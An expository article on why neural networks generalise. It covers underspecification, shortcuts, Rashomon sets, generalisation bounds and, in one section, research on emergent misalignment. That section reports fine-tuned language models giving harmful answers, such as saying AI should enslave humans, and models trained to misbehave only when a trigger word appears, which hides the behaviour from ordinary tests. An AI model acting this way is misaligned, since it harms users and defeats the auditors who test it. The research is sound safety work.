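Some researchers conclude from results like those of Zhang and colleagues that neural networks require a new theory of generalisation. Wilson disagrees, and reproduces the surprising behaviour in much simpler models. One example is benign overfitting, in which a model fits noise perfectly but still generalises well on structured data. Both his penalised polynomial and a Gaussian process can do this. In one experiment, a Gaussian process fitted every label in a set of training photographs, including the wrong ones. Its accuracy on new images remained reasonable, but fell steadily as the number of wrong labels increased.

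Double descent is a pattern in which error on new cases first falls as a model gains parameters, then rises, and then falls again. It takes only a few sensors to produce the later rise and fall. Suppose several noisy sensors measure a quantity, and a linear model has to recover it from two training examples:

| True quantity | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | Sensor 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
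| 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 |

The weights are the least-squares fit or, where several sets fit perfectly, the set with the smallest sum of squared weights. The last column below gives the typical (root-mean-square) error when the true quantity is 3 and each reading has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Sensors used | Weights | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 3.33, −2.22 | 0.52 |
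| 3 | 0.27, 0.26, 0.44 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.22, 0.22, 0.29, 0.25 | 0.06 |

With two sensors and two examples, only one pair of weights fits perfectly, and those weights have to be extreme to match the noise. With three or four sensors, many sets of weights fit perfectly, and the smallest set spreads the weight across the sensors and averages out the noise. The improvement therefore comes from the rule for choosing among perfect fits. Wilson notes that physicists had described double descent by 1989, thirty years before machine learning researchers made it well known.

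These reproductions are good evidence that neither phenomenon is unique to neural networks. They are weaker evidence that the same mechanism is at work in networks and in the other models, because the polynomial and the Gaussian process use fixed features while networks learn theirs. Wilson himself lists feature learning among the ways networks are distinctive.

### The prospects for a theory of training

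Simon and colleagues think that older theories of learning cannot explain the success of neural networks, and that a new one is emerging from the study of training. They call the new theory "learning mechanics", by analogy with physics. Their evidence includes simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, regularities in very large networks, and empirical laws. One such law is that a language model's loss on new text falls as a predictable power of the amount of data, computation and parameters, although nobody can yet derive the exponents in realistic cases.

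The learning rate also affects which kind of solution training finds. If the loss is ½·c·w², where w is a weight and c is the curvature, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηc). When c exceeds 2/η, w overshoots the minimum by more at each step. In many networks trained on the full dataset at each step, the largest curvature of the loss rises until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. A larger learning rate therefore leads to flatter solutions, even if developers chose it only to save time.

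According to Simon and colleagues, a theory is hard to develop mainly because networks are complex, not because they are opaque. Researchers can record every weight, gradient and training example, and they know the rule that updates the weights. The two-sensor machine supports this view, because anyone who knows the starting weights can calculate where training will end. Simon and colleagues report that some larger networks also have quantities that, like w1 − w2, stay constant when training uses very small steps.

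In networks with billions of weights, however, complexity can hinder an auditor as much as opacity does. Simon and colleagues describe current understanding as primitive. They seek a theory that accurately predicts average behaviour rather than one that gives worst-case guarantees, and they expect it to break down in some special cases. Such a theory could predict a network's average error very accurately without predicting what the network does when a sensor fails.

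## Models that pass the same tests but behave differently in use

Underspecification occurs when several models fit the training and test data equally well but behave differently in use. In the two-sensor machine, for example, every pair of weights that sums to 2 passes the same tests, but the pairs give different outputs once a sensor fails. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for the same problem in large practical systems. They call a pipeline (the full procedure for training and validating a model) underspecified if it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance.

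Overfitting and distribution shift can also make a trained model fail, but the pattern of failure is different. The table uses the two-sensor machine. The weights for overfitting come from the earlier example of two noisy sensors and two training examples.

| Problem | Case | Held-out test | Result in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Training on two noisy examples gives the weights (3.33, −2.22) | Large errors | Large errors |
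| Distribution shift alone | The correct output changes from twice the quantity to three times | No errors | Every pair that sums to 2 is wrong by the same amount |
| Underspecification | The second sensor fails | No errors | Depends on the pair |

A held-out test detects overfitting but not the other two problems. When the correct output changes to three times the quantity, no pair that fits the training data works. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural mismatch. When the second sensor fails, the pair (2, 0) still works, so the pipeline could have returned a good model, but nothing in it favoured that model over the others.

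*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2022) describes underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and the ones their pipeline enforces. Any property the pipeline does not enforce may depend on arbitrary details such as the order of the training examples or the hardware.

### Fifty networks that differed only in their random seed

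To measure this dependence, the researchers trained sets of models with pipelines that were identical except for the random seed, the number that starts a program's random-number generator. The seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training examples.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. All fifty had practically the same accuracy on ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. They then ran stress tests, which check a model under conditions that the ordinary test set does not cover. These tests used versions of the same photographs with added pixelation or motion blur, or with altered contrast or brightness. On some of these, accuracy varied between the fifty networks by orders of magnitude more than on the original photographs. A network that did well on one kind of corruption did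 not necessarily do well on another, so a developer could not solve the problem by picking the network with the best score on blurred images.

More data did not remove the effect. The researchers took a larger model that had already trained on 300 million images and changed the seed only for a final, shorter round of training, and the results on corrupted images varied in a similar way. They found comparable problems in every other application they examined:

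| Application | What the standard tests left open |
|---|---|
| Detecting eye disease from retinal photographs | Performance on a type of camera absent from the training data |
| Recognising skin conditions from photographs | Accuracy for patients with different skin types |
| Language tasks | How far the model relied on correlations between gender and occupation |
| Predicting acute kidney injury from hospital records | Whether the model relied on signals about the patient's body or about how the hospital operates |
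| Predicting disease from genetic data | Performance in other patient populations |

The results for the eye and skin models show that a good score on held-out data is weak evidence of how well a model will work with a new camera, even when every training run scores well. Approved products may not have the same fault, because the team validated these research prototypes only on randomly held-out data, and medical device regulators usually require more.

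The seed experiments measure only how much models differ from one another. If all fifty networks had failed on blurred photographs in the same way, comparing them would not have revealed the problem. D'Amour and Heller therefore recommend that developers write down the requirements for each application and design stress tests for them. Developers need to know how people will use the model to do this, and they have to repeat the work as conditions change.

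### Shortcuts

The bright pixel that some networks used to classify handwritten digits was a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts the rules a model could learn by the data they work on. Overfitted rules fit the training data but do poorly on held-out data from the same source. Shortcuts do well on both but fail on data from a different source, where the rule the designers intended still works.

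Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two classes perfectly: the shape of the object, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A network using any of these rules would pass a held-out test from the same source. This one learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to that of random guessing when the researchers moved the objects to other corners. According to the researchers, a convolutional network could not have used this shortcut, because its design makes it treat all parts of an image alike. A hard bias like this can therefore exclude a shortcut, but only if someone has anticipated it.

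One network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did well on scans from the hospitals that supplied its training data but surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal marker on the scan, and used this to predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. Image classifiers have also learned to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and fail when the cow is on a beach.

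Shortcuts and differences between seeds both result from underspecification, but they need different tests. A learner with a strong bias towards a shortcut will use it in every run. In the two-sensor machine, every run of gradient descent that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), so repeated training shows no variation, yet the output is wrong whenever a sensor fails. Agreement between training runs is therefore not evidence that the model uses the intended feature. To detect a shortcut, someone has to think of which feature the model might be using and collect cases where that feature and the intended one lead to different answers.

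Geirhos and colleagues warned in 2020 that larger datasets would not remove shortcuts, because even very large datasets contain systematic associations, such as that between cows and grass. Work on newer systems supports this warning. *Chimera* (2025) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on diagrams. The models often answered from background knowledge, or from superficial patterns in the wording of the question, without using the diagram. These shortcuts tended to be more pronounced in larger models, which presumably have more knowledge to draw on. *PragMatch* (2026), a benchmark for such models, cites a demonstration in which vision-language models answered diagram questions better than chance after researchers removed the diagram. Removing the image is an easy and effective check, but it detects only shortcuts in the text.

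### Sets of equally good models

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described the existence of many different models that explain the same data about equally well as the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, made the idea precise. They start with a class of models, a reference model that performs acceptably and a tolerance ε. The Rashomon set contains every model f in the class for which

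expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference model + ε

Instead of asking how much one model relies on a feature, an analyst can then ask how much any model in this set does. Fisher and colleagues define a model's reliance on a feature as a ratio:

reliance = expected loss with the feature scrambled / ordinary expected loss

Scrambling a feature means giving each case the feature's value from another, randomly chosen case. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means the model's loss doubles when the feature is scrambled.

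For the two-sensor machine, suppose that the readings and the random noise in the correct outputs each have a variance of 1. Every pair of weights with w1 + w2 = 2 then has an expected squared loss of 1, the lowest any pair can achieve. Scrambling the first sensor's readings raises the loss to 1 + 2·w1², so the reliance on that sensor is 9 for the pair (2, 0), 3 for (1, 1) and 1 for (0, 2). If the weights can't be negative, reliance ranges from 1 to 9 across the whole set. The data therefore barely constrain how much the model depends on the first sensor, and an auditor could not learn this from the weights of a single fitted model.

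Fisher and colleagues used this method to study COMPAS, a commercial system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its formula is secret, so they examined a broad class of models that reproduce its scores fairly well. They concluded that race, sex and features that stand in for them were probably not the main factors in the scores. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one good model in their class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. When they published the method, nobody knew how to calculate the range for neural networks.

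Researchers have since concentrated on predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models give different predictions for the same case, even when that case comes from the same source as the training data. *Temporal Predictive Multiplicity* (2026) extends the idea to forecasting, where equally accurate models can predict different paths over time. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) adds the case in which two models make the same prediction but appear to base it on different features. Comparing only the models' outputs would not reveal this difference, but their predictions could differ if one of the features stopped being reliable.

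The disagreement can look more or less serious depending on the measure. One common measure, ambiguity, is the share of cases on which at least two models in the set disagree. Suppose there are 100 models and 1,000 cases, and each model departs from the majority on one case, different for each model. Ambiguity is then 10%, although any two models disagree on only 0.2% of the cases.

The models' accuracy also limits how often they can disagree. If two models each make mistakes on 30% of the cases in a yes-or-no task, they can disagree on at most 60%, because exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree. They may also make the same mistakes and never disagree. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) derives a limit of this kind for any finite number of models and compares it with data on 17,542 releases from prisons in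 Catalonia, where the authorities have used a statistical tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to assess inmates' risk of reoffending. Singh and Castillo fitted many simple scoring models with different coefficients but similar accuracy. These models agreed with one another considerably more often than the limit required.

This suggests that a large set of good models does not always lead to arbitrary decisions. However, the study considered only scoring rules with whole-number weights in which every feature changed the risk in the expected direction. Those restrictions exclude many models that might have disagreed more, and the models' agreement was measured only on inmates from the same prison system.

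Several proposals deal with the disagreement that remains. Singh and Castillo suggest giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of the good models assigns. This settles every dispute in the inmate's favour, but it misses at least as many reoffenders as any single model in the set, and outside auditors have already criticised RisCanvi for missing too many. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, instead correct training labels that no good model can predict, and use validation data to adjust models where they are biased or contradict each other. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats disagreement as something for auditors of decision systems to measure. These proposals help with cases like those in the validation data, but not with the two-sensor machine, because no validation case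 has a broken sensor, and averaging the candidates (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives (1, 1), which is wrong whichever sensor fails.

### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Large language models are hard to test because they respond to almost any request, while the fine-tuning data may cover only one kind. In that case, the data do not specify how the model should respond to other requests.

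In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help with a program, and the answer was code with a security flaw that it did not mention. The fine-tuned model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time on separate coding tasks. It also gave misaligned answers, meaning harmful or malicious ones, 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model never did. One answer stated that AI should enslave humans, and another suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

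They also fine-tuned models on three other datasets as controls:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, without explanation | 20% |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example for teaching | No similar effect |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | No similar effect |

The third dataset contains the same code as the first but different requests, so the answers alone did not determine what the model learned. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent behind the answers, as the model represents it, matters more than their content. An engineer who tested the fine-tuned models only on writing insecure code would have had no reason to expect them to behave so differently on other tasks.

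The figure of 20% applies to a small set of questions that the researchers selected, so it is not the rate a typical user would see. The effect was almost absent in weaker models and reached about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. It was stronger when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the training data, such as a Python string. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a model only on number sequences from a model that had been told to be evil. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model also gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions had the same structure as the training examples. Other researchers have produced the effect at rates of up to 40% by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports.

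One possible explanation is that further training erodes a model's earlier safety training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, provide some support for this. They fine-tuned models on answers from an online chemistry forum and found broad misalignment even when they used only the answers with the most votes, although those with the fewest votes caused more.

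However, erosion of safety training is probably not the whole explanation. Betley and colleagues found no similar effect with secure code, and models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests. The effect also appeared in a base model, which has learned to continue text but has not been trained to be safe or helpful. Because this model answered every question with code, the researchers placed their questions inside a small web program. It then gave misaligned answers at a high rate after training on insecure code, but not after training on secure code.

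### Predicting which questions are affected

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data and that its spread is predictable. They ran the prompts from each fine-tuning dataset through the original model and recorded its activations, the numbers that a network computes internally for a given input, at a middle layer. Averaging these gave a centre for the dataset. For each of 822 other prompts they then calculated

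distance = 1 − cos(angle between the prompt's activations and the centre)

which is 0 when the two point in the same direction. Afterwards they fine-tuned the model, collected its answers to the 822 prompts and had another language model score how harmful each answer was, from 0 to 100.

Prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 is a perfect inverse ordering. Before fine-tuning there was almost no correlation (−0.07).

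The method predicts the average score of a group of prompts much better than the score of a single prompt, and the researchers calculated the correlation after averaging the scores of up to 20 prompts with similar distances. Suppose that distance accounts for only 5% of the variation in scores between individual prompts, a correlation of about −0.22. Averaging over 20 prompts keeps that 5% but divides the other 95% by 20, to 4.75% of the original variation. Distance then accounts for 5/9.75, or 51%, of the variation between groups, a correlation of about −0.72. The reported result could therefore occur even if distance predicts the score of any one prompt only weakly. The researchers also reported the correlation for the layer where it was strongest, although many other layers gave similar results.

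In the main version of the method, the distance depends only on the prompts in the training data. If someone kept the same questions and replaced bad medical advice with good advice, every distance would stay the same, but there would be much less reason to expect harmful answers. So the method can indicate where misalignment will be strongest if it occurs, but not whether a dataset will cause it.

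Li and colleagues also question a popular explanation, according to which fine-tuning switches the model to an evil persona. If that were right, they reason, models that simply receive an instruction to act evil should show the same relation between distance and harmfulness. They tested this with models fine-tuned on insecure code, with the original models under such an instruction, and with the original models after eight examples of evil answers:

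| Model | Fine-tuned | Instructed to be evil | Given eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.856 | −0.079 | 0.228 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.644 | −0.280 | −0.005 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.645 | −0.663 | 0.773 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.836 | 0.693 | 0.720 |

With the evil instruction, the average correlation is close to zero, but the models differ widely. In Olmo the correlation is as strong as with fine-tuning, and in Gemma it is strong in the opposite direction. The paper concludes that prompting doesn't show the trend seen with fine-tuning, and that this rebuts the persona explanation. The results do count against a single general persona that works the same way in every model and after every kind of training, but they don't rule out that something like a persona contributes to the effect.

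The dependence on training data is better supported. When the researchers put the same training content in a different format, such as medical advice written as code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. They also tested a proposed remedy, which is to find and remove the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to misalignment. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction reduced the share of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised the share to 15.3%.

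### Training runs, starting models and overlap

Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to fine-tune a model on a narrow task without causing broad misalignment. They trained one model on risky financial advice using many learning-rate schedules. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had learned the financial data at least as well as the other but behaved better elsewhere. With more than 200 test questions, the largest difference in behaviour between such runs was only 2 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. In general, the better a model had learned the narrow data, the more misaligned it became.

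The researchers cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches the general solution much more easily than a narrow one, as judged by measures of efficiency and stability. That would be a case of implicit bias. The learning-rate experiment is consistent with this explanation, but it covers only one model and one dataset, and different optimisers or added penalties might have had more effect.

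Zhang and colleagues also used a lasso regression to predict how harmless the model's answers to each question would be after fine-tuning, based on the activations that the question produced beforehand. The regression explained between 20% and 50% of the variation for questions that they had left out of the fit. Unlike the average over 20 prompts, this is a result for individual questions. But fitting the regression required scores from the fine-tuned model on other questions, so someone would have to fine-tune the model before making the prediction.

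A further experiment suggests why similarity to the training data matters. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for training prompts and test prompts in similar directions. The shifts were more alike when the test prompt's activations had overlapped more with those of the training prompts before fine-tuning. At a middle layer, this overlap accounted for 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with about 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it accounted for only 26%. If the training prompts all come from one domain and all have harmful answers, nothing in them distinguishes that domain from related ones, so the change spreads to whatever the model represents similarly.

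### Unpredictable or only unpredicted

Emergent misalignment came as a surprise, and Li and colleagues describe its discovery as an accident. But their results and those of Zhang and colleagues show that part of the pattern was already visible in the models before fine-tuning, so it could have been partly predicted. The differences between seeds are also predictable in principle, because a training run is a calculation, and repeating it with the same seed, data and hardware behaviour should produce much the same network. In practice, developers of large networks have no quicker way to find out how a model will behave than to train it and observe it.

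The methods available in 2026 fall well short of that. None of these studies predicted, before anyone had run the training, whether a particular new dataset would cause misalignment, or how much. Small changes in wording also make prediction harder. Li and colleagues added random tokens (words or fragments of words) to the end of eight questions, which left their meaning largely unchanged. The average harmfulness of the answers to a single question then varied by 50 to 75 points out of 100, depending on the model. Distance from the training data barely predicted these changes, with correlations between −0.12 and −0.06. Fitting a direction in the activations to the harmfulness scores worked better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but again required results from the fine-tuned model.

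An auditor can use these findings to decide what to test first. Questions that resemble the fine-tuning data, in subject or format, are the most likely to show a problem, and it is better to try several wordings of each than one. But a model that passes may still have a problem. Betley and colleagues also produced models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word, and tests without the trigger would not reveal this behaviour.

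## What can be proved about error on unseen data

A generalisation bound is a proved upper limit on a model's error on new cases that holds with a stated probability. The simplest one concerns a single model that developers fixed before they saw the test cases. Suppose the n test cases are independent draws from one source and each answer is either right or wrong. The true error is the error rate over the whole source. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, states that the probability of the true error exceeding the test error by t or more is at most

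e^(−2nt²)

Setting this equal to a small number δ and solving for t gives the margin

t = √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 test cases and δ = 0.01, the margin is √(4.61/20,000), or about 0.015. If a model gets 2% of these cases wrong, its true error is below about 3.5%, with 99% confidence. The 99% means that at most one in 100 randomly drawn test sets would understate the true error by more than the margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

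The calculation uses nothing about the model except its mistakes, so it works equally well for a regression with two weights and a network with billions.

### Models chosen with the data

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the training error of a trained model, because training used the same data to choose the model. Suppose 1,024 models answer ten yes-or-no questions by guessing. On average, one of them gets all ten right. A developer who picks that model sees an error of zero, although its true error is 50%.

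The remedy is to make the guarantee hold for every candidate at once. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). If a developer tries 100 models on the same 10,000 test cases and keeps the best, each model's guarantee can have a hundredth of the permitted failure probability. The margin becomes √(ln(100/0.01)/20,000), or 0.021, which is only about 0.6 percentage points wider than for a single model.

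Training chooses among far more candidates than that, but their shares need not be equal. Before seeing the data, someone gives each hypothesis h a weight P(h), with weights that add up to at most 1. Each hypothesis then has a permitted failure probability of P(h)·δ, and its margin t(h) follows from

e^(−2n·t(h)²) = P(h)·δ

which gives

t(h) = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

The failure probabilities add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis, including the one that training selected, has a true error of at most its training error plus t(h). This is the countable-hypothesis bound, which Wilson uses to argue that long-standing theory can explain how large networks generalise.

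The weights P(h) are called a prior, but they don't have to reflect anyone's beliefs. As long as they don't depend on the training data, the bound is valid, and a poor choice only makes it looser.

### File size as a measure of complexity

One way to choose the prior is to give a model stored in a file of C bits a weight of about 2^(−C), so that ln(1/P(h)) is about C·ln 2. (A small correction keeps the sum of the weights below 1.) Developers have to fix the file format and the program that reads it in advance. With a million training examples and δ = 0.01, the margins are:

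| File size | Amount added to the training error |
|---|---|
| 1 MB | 1.67 |
| 100 kB | 0.53 |
| 10 kB | 0.17 |
| 1 kB | 0.05 |

The bound in the first row is vacuous, because no error rate can exceed 1. The second is useless for a yes-or-no question, because a coin toss gets it right half the time. The third is informative if the training error is low.

Researchers can sometimes store a large network in a surprisingly small file by restricting training to a limited number of directions in the space of weights and rounding the resulting values to a few bits each. Wilson cites a bound by Lotfi and colleagues that uses this kind of compression on a network with millions of parameters. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the network's true error is at most 16.6% with at least 95% probability, compared with 90% error for random guessing.

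These results are consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. If the labels had no pattern, no short file would reproduce them, and the training error in the bound would be high.

### VC dimension and uniform convergence

Other bounds depend on the whole class of hypotheses instead of the one that training selects. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number d for which the class can label some set of d inputs in all 2^d ways. For straight lines that divide a plane into two classes, it is 3. The generalisation gap is then at most of the order of

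√( d·ln n / n )

If the constant in front is 1 and there are a million examples, this comes to 0.04 for d = 100 but 3.7 for d = 1,000,000.

This is an example of uniform convergence, in which one margin covers every hypothesis in the class. A related measure, Rademacher complexity, measures how well, on average, the class can match random labels on the training inputs. Both measures give vacuous bounds for networks like those that fitted random labels in 2016, because a class that can fit any labels on the training inputs could do so with a hypothesis that is useless on other inputs, and the margin has to cover that hypothesis too.

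Researchers tried to save the approach by counting only hypotheses that training is likely to reach, such as those whose weights stay close to their starting values. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) tested the resulting bounds on five-layer networks that classified handwritten digits. Each network was trained until it classified 99% of its training examples correctly by a wide margin. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds rose by a factor of nearly 5 because the weights moved further from their starting values. The bounds scaled better with the amount of data when each training step used a larger batch of examples.

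Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that, in some cases, no refinement of this kind can work. They constructed learning problems, including one with a linear classifier, in which every hypothesis that training selects has a true error of at most a small ε. Even when the class contains only these hypotheses, uniform convergence gives a margin of at least 1 − ε.

A made-up learner shows how this can happen. Suppose the inputs are the numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, arranged in a circle, and the learner sees 100 of them. It returns a rule that is correct everywhere except at the number after each training input. The rule's true error is 0.01%, and it usually makes no training errors. But if every number in the training set had been one lower, the learner would have returned a rule that gets the whole original set wrong. A margin that covers every rule the learner might return must therefore be at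 least 99.99 percentage points, the difference between this second rule's error on the original set and its true error. That makes the margin nearly vacuous, even though every rule the learner might return has a true error of only 0.01%.

Nagarajan and Kolter think real networks may resemble this learner, with decision boundaries that are simple at a large scale but have tiny irregularities. Their proof does not cover training with an explicit penalty on the weights, where uniform convergence might still work.

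### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the countable-hypothesis bound from one hypothesis to a probability distribution Q over hypotheses. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) They limit the average error of models drawn at random from Q. Developers can choose Q after seeing the data, though the prior P must still be independent of them. The term ln(1/P(h)) gives way to the relative entropy

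KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h)·ln( Q(h) / P(h) )

which measures how far Q is from P.

Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 1,024 hypotheses. If Q puts all its probability on one of them, its KL divergence from the prior is ln 1,024, or about 6.9. If 256 of them fit the data equally well and Q spreads its probability evenly over those, the divergence is only ln 4, or about 1.4. The bound is tighter because there is no need to specify which of the 256 to use. In a network, the bound is likewise tighter when Q can spread over a broad, flat region of weights. When Q puts all its probability on one hypothesis, the result is very close to the countable-hypothesis bound, so PAC-Bayes methods can also cover a single trained network.

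Another version uses the probability that random weights fit the whole training set. If P(S) is this probability and m the number of training examples, Mingard and colleagues give the approximate relation

true error ≤ ln(1/P(S)) / m

If random weights fit 1,000 real yes-or-no labels with probability e^(−100), or about 10^(−43), the bound on error is 10%. For random labels, the probability would typically be no more than about 2^(−1,000), and the bound would be about 69%, which is worse than the 50% error expected from guessing. The bound can therefore distinguish a task with a pattern from one without, even if the same network fits both perfectly. It applies to a network drawn at random from those that fit the data, so using it for one trained by gradient descent requires evidence that the two behave alike.

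### Language models

The tokens in a document are not independent, so early bounds for language models treated whole documents as the independent cases. But these models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents, so researchers had to compress the models more than a hundredfold, which ruined their performance.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, treat each token as a case. For each position in the training text, they keep the preceding text fixed and take the model's average loss over fresh draws of the next token. They then bound the average of these values over all positions. The loss, measured in nats, is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token.

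The bound holds for a modified model. The researchers quantise the weights, which means rounding each to a few bits. They also smooth the predictions by mixing in a little random guessing, so that no token has a probability near zero and an almost unlimited loss. With N parameters, D training tokens and b bits per parameter, the complexity is

C ≈ (N/D)·b·ln 2

Three quantities determine the bound: the number of parameters per token, the variation in the loss from token to token, and the loss in performance from quantisation. Finzi and colleagues estimate the terms for a typical model with a vocabulary of V = 50,000 tokens, 3 bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter:

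| Term added to the training loss | Approximate size in nats |
|---|---|
| Complexity times the loss of random guessing, C·ln V | 1.2 |
| Cost of smoothing, √(2C) | 0.5 |
| Cost of quantisation | 0.1 |
| Variation in the loss | 0.03 |

The total is about 1.8 nats, so a training loss of 2 nats gives a bound of 3.8, compared with about 11 for random guessing. At a loss of 2 nats, the model typically assigns the actual next token a probability of 14%; at 3.8, about 2%. The bound is far from vacuous, but it guarantees much less than the performance it is meant to explain.

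The researchers evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, to see how it changes with scale. They used versions with about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a given amount of computing, and left out the largest model because it did not quantise properly. The bound improved as the models grew, because the training loss, the variation in the loss and the increase in loss from quantisation all fell. The two largest terms in the table did not shrink, because they depend on the ratio of parameters to tokens and the number of bits, which were both fixed.

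Finzi and colleagues also estimate complexity without counting parameters. They consider two people who train identical copies of a model while one sends the other the training text. Each token takes as many bits to send as the current model's loss on it. Subtracting the bits needed to send the text with the finished model leaves an approximate upper limit on the information that training put into the model. In the Pythia family, this limit grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of parameters, so complexity per token falls as models grow. For models of this size, the method gives a weaker bound than quantisation, but Finzi and colleagues expect it to give a lower estimate of complexity once models reach about 20 to 30 billion parameters.

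The bound does not directly cover new documents, because the preceding text always comes from the training data. It doesn't cover text the model writes itself either, and Finzi and colleagues suggest that a bound on the quality of such text might be more relevant.

Another method counts the active features in a learned dictionary of a model's internal features, instead of counting the model's weights. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) reports a bound of 14.84 bits per token for the small language model GPT-2 Small, against 15.62 for random guessing. The bound therefore guarantees only that the model typically gives the right token about 1.7 times the probability that a random guess would. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rose to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is higher than the figure for random guessing.

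Developers can get a stronger guarantee if they keep the model fixed and use the data only to choose a prompt, the instruction given to the model. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of 50,000²⁰ possibilities. With equal weights and 1,000 examples, the countable-hypothesis bound adds 0.33 to the error on those examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) proposes priors that are more informative than equal weights. A prior that gave each token of the chosen prompt a typical probability of one in 20 would reduce the added 0.33 to 0.18. The examples must be new to the model, because the calculation treats everything learned earlier as fixed.

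### Why some bounds cannot always be tight

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) asked whether a bound can be close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. They studied the overparameterised setting, which they defined as having a training set too small for any algorithm to learn all the possibilities under consideration.

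Gastpar and colleagues first considered bounds that depend only on the training data and the chosen hypothesis. Suppose there are 1,000 images, each with one of two labels, and a learner trains on 500 of them and returns a hypothesis that fits all 500. If the hypothesis is the correct labelling, the true error is zero. If the learner picked at random among the labellings that fit, about half of the other 500 labels are wrong, and the true error is about 25%. The training data and the hypothesis can be the same in both cases, so any formula based only on them gives the same value, which must be wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one case. Gastpar and colleagues prove that, in such a setting, these bounds are off by about this much for nearly half of all combinations of algorithm and data source.

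Bounds that also use information about the training algorithm might do better. Stability bounds, for example, depend on how much the loss changes after replacing one training example and retraining. They are hard to use in practice. According to *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026), calculating the strictest version is usually intractable for deep networks, because it requires finding the worst case over all training sets and test inputs. *Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2025) reports that its estimated bounds were typically close to ten times the actual worst-case gap, though most were below 100%.

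Gastpar and colleagues prove that knowing the algorithm does not remove the difficulty. In the earlier example with 19 values, a learner that prefers straight lines returns f₁(x) = x. Its true error is zero if f₁ is the truth, but 16/19, or 84%, if the truth is the cubic f₂, which agrees with f₁ only at the three observed inputs. The observed data are the same in both cases, so a bound that is valid for both must be at least 84%, which is very loose when the learner is right. For algorithms with a similar preference on a task with 11 labels, the researchers show that any estimate of the true error is wrong by at least 0.45 with probability above 40%.

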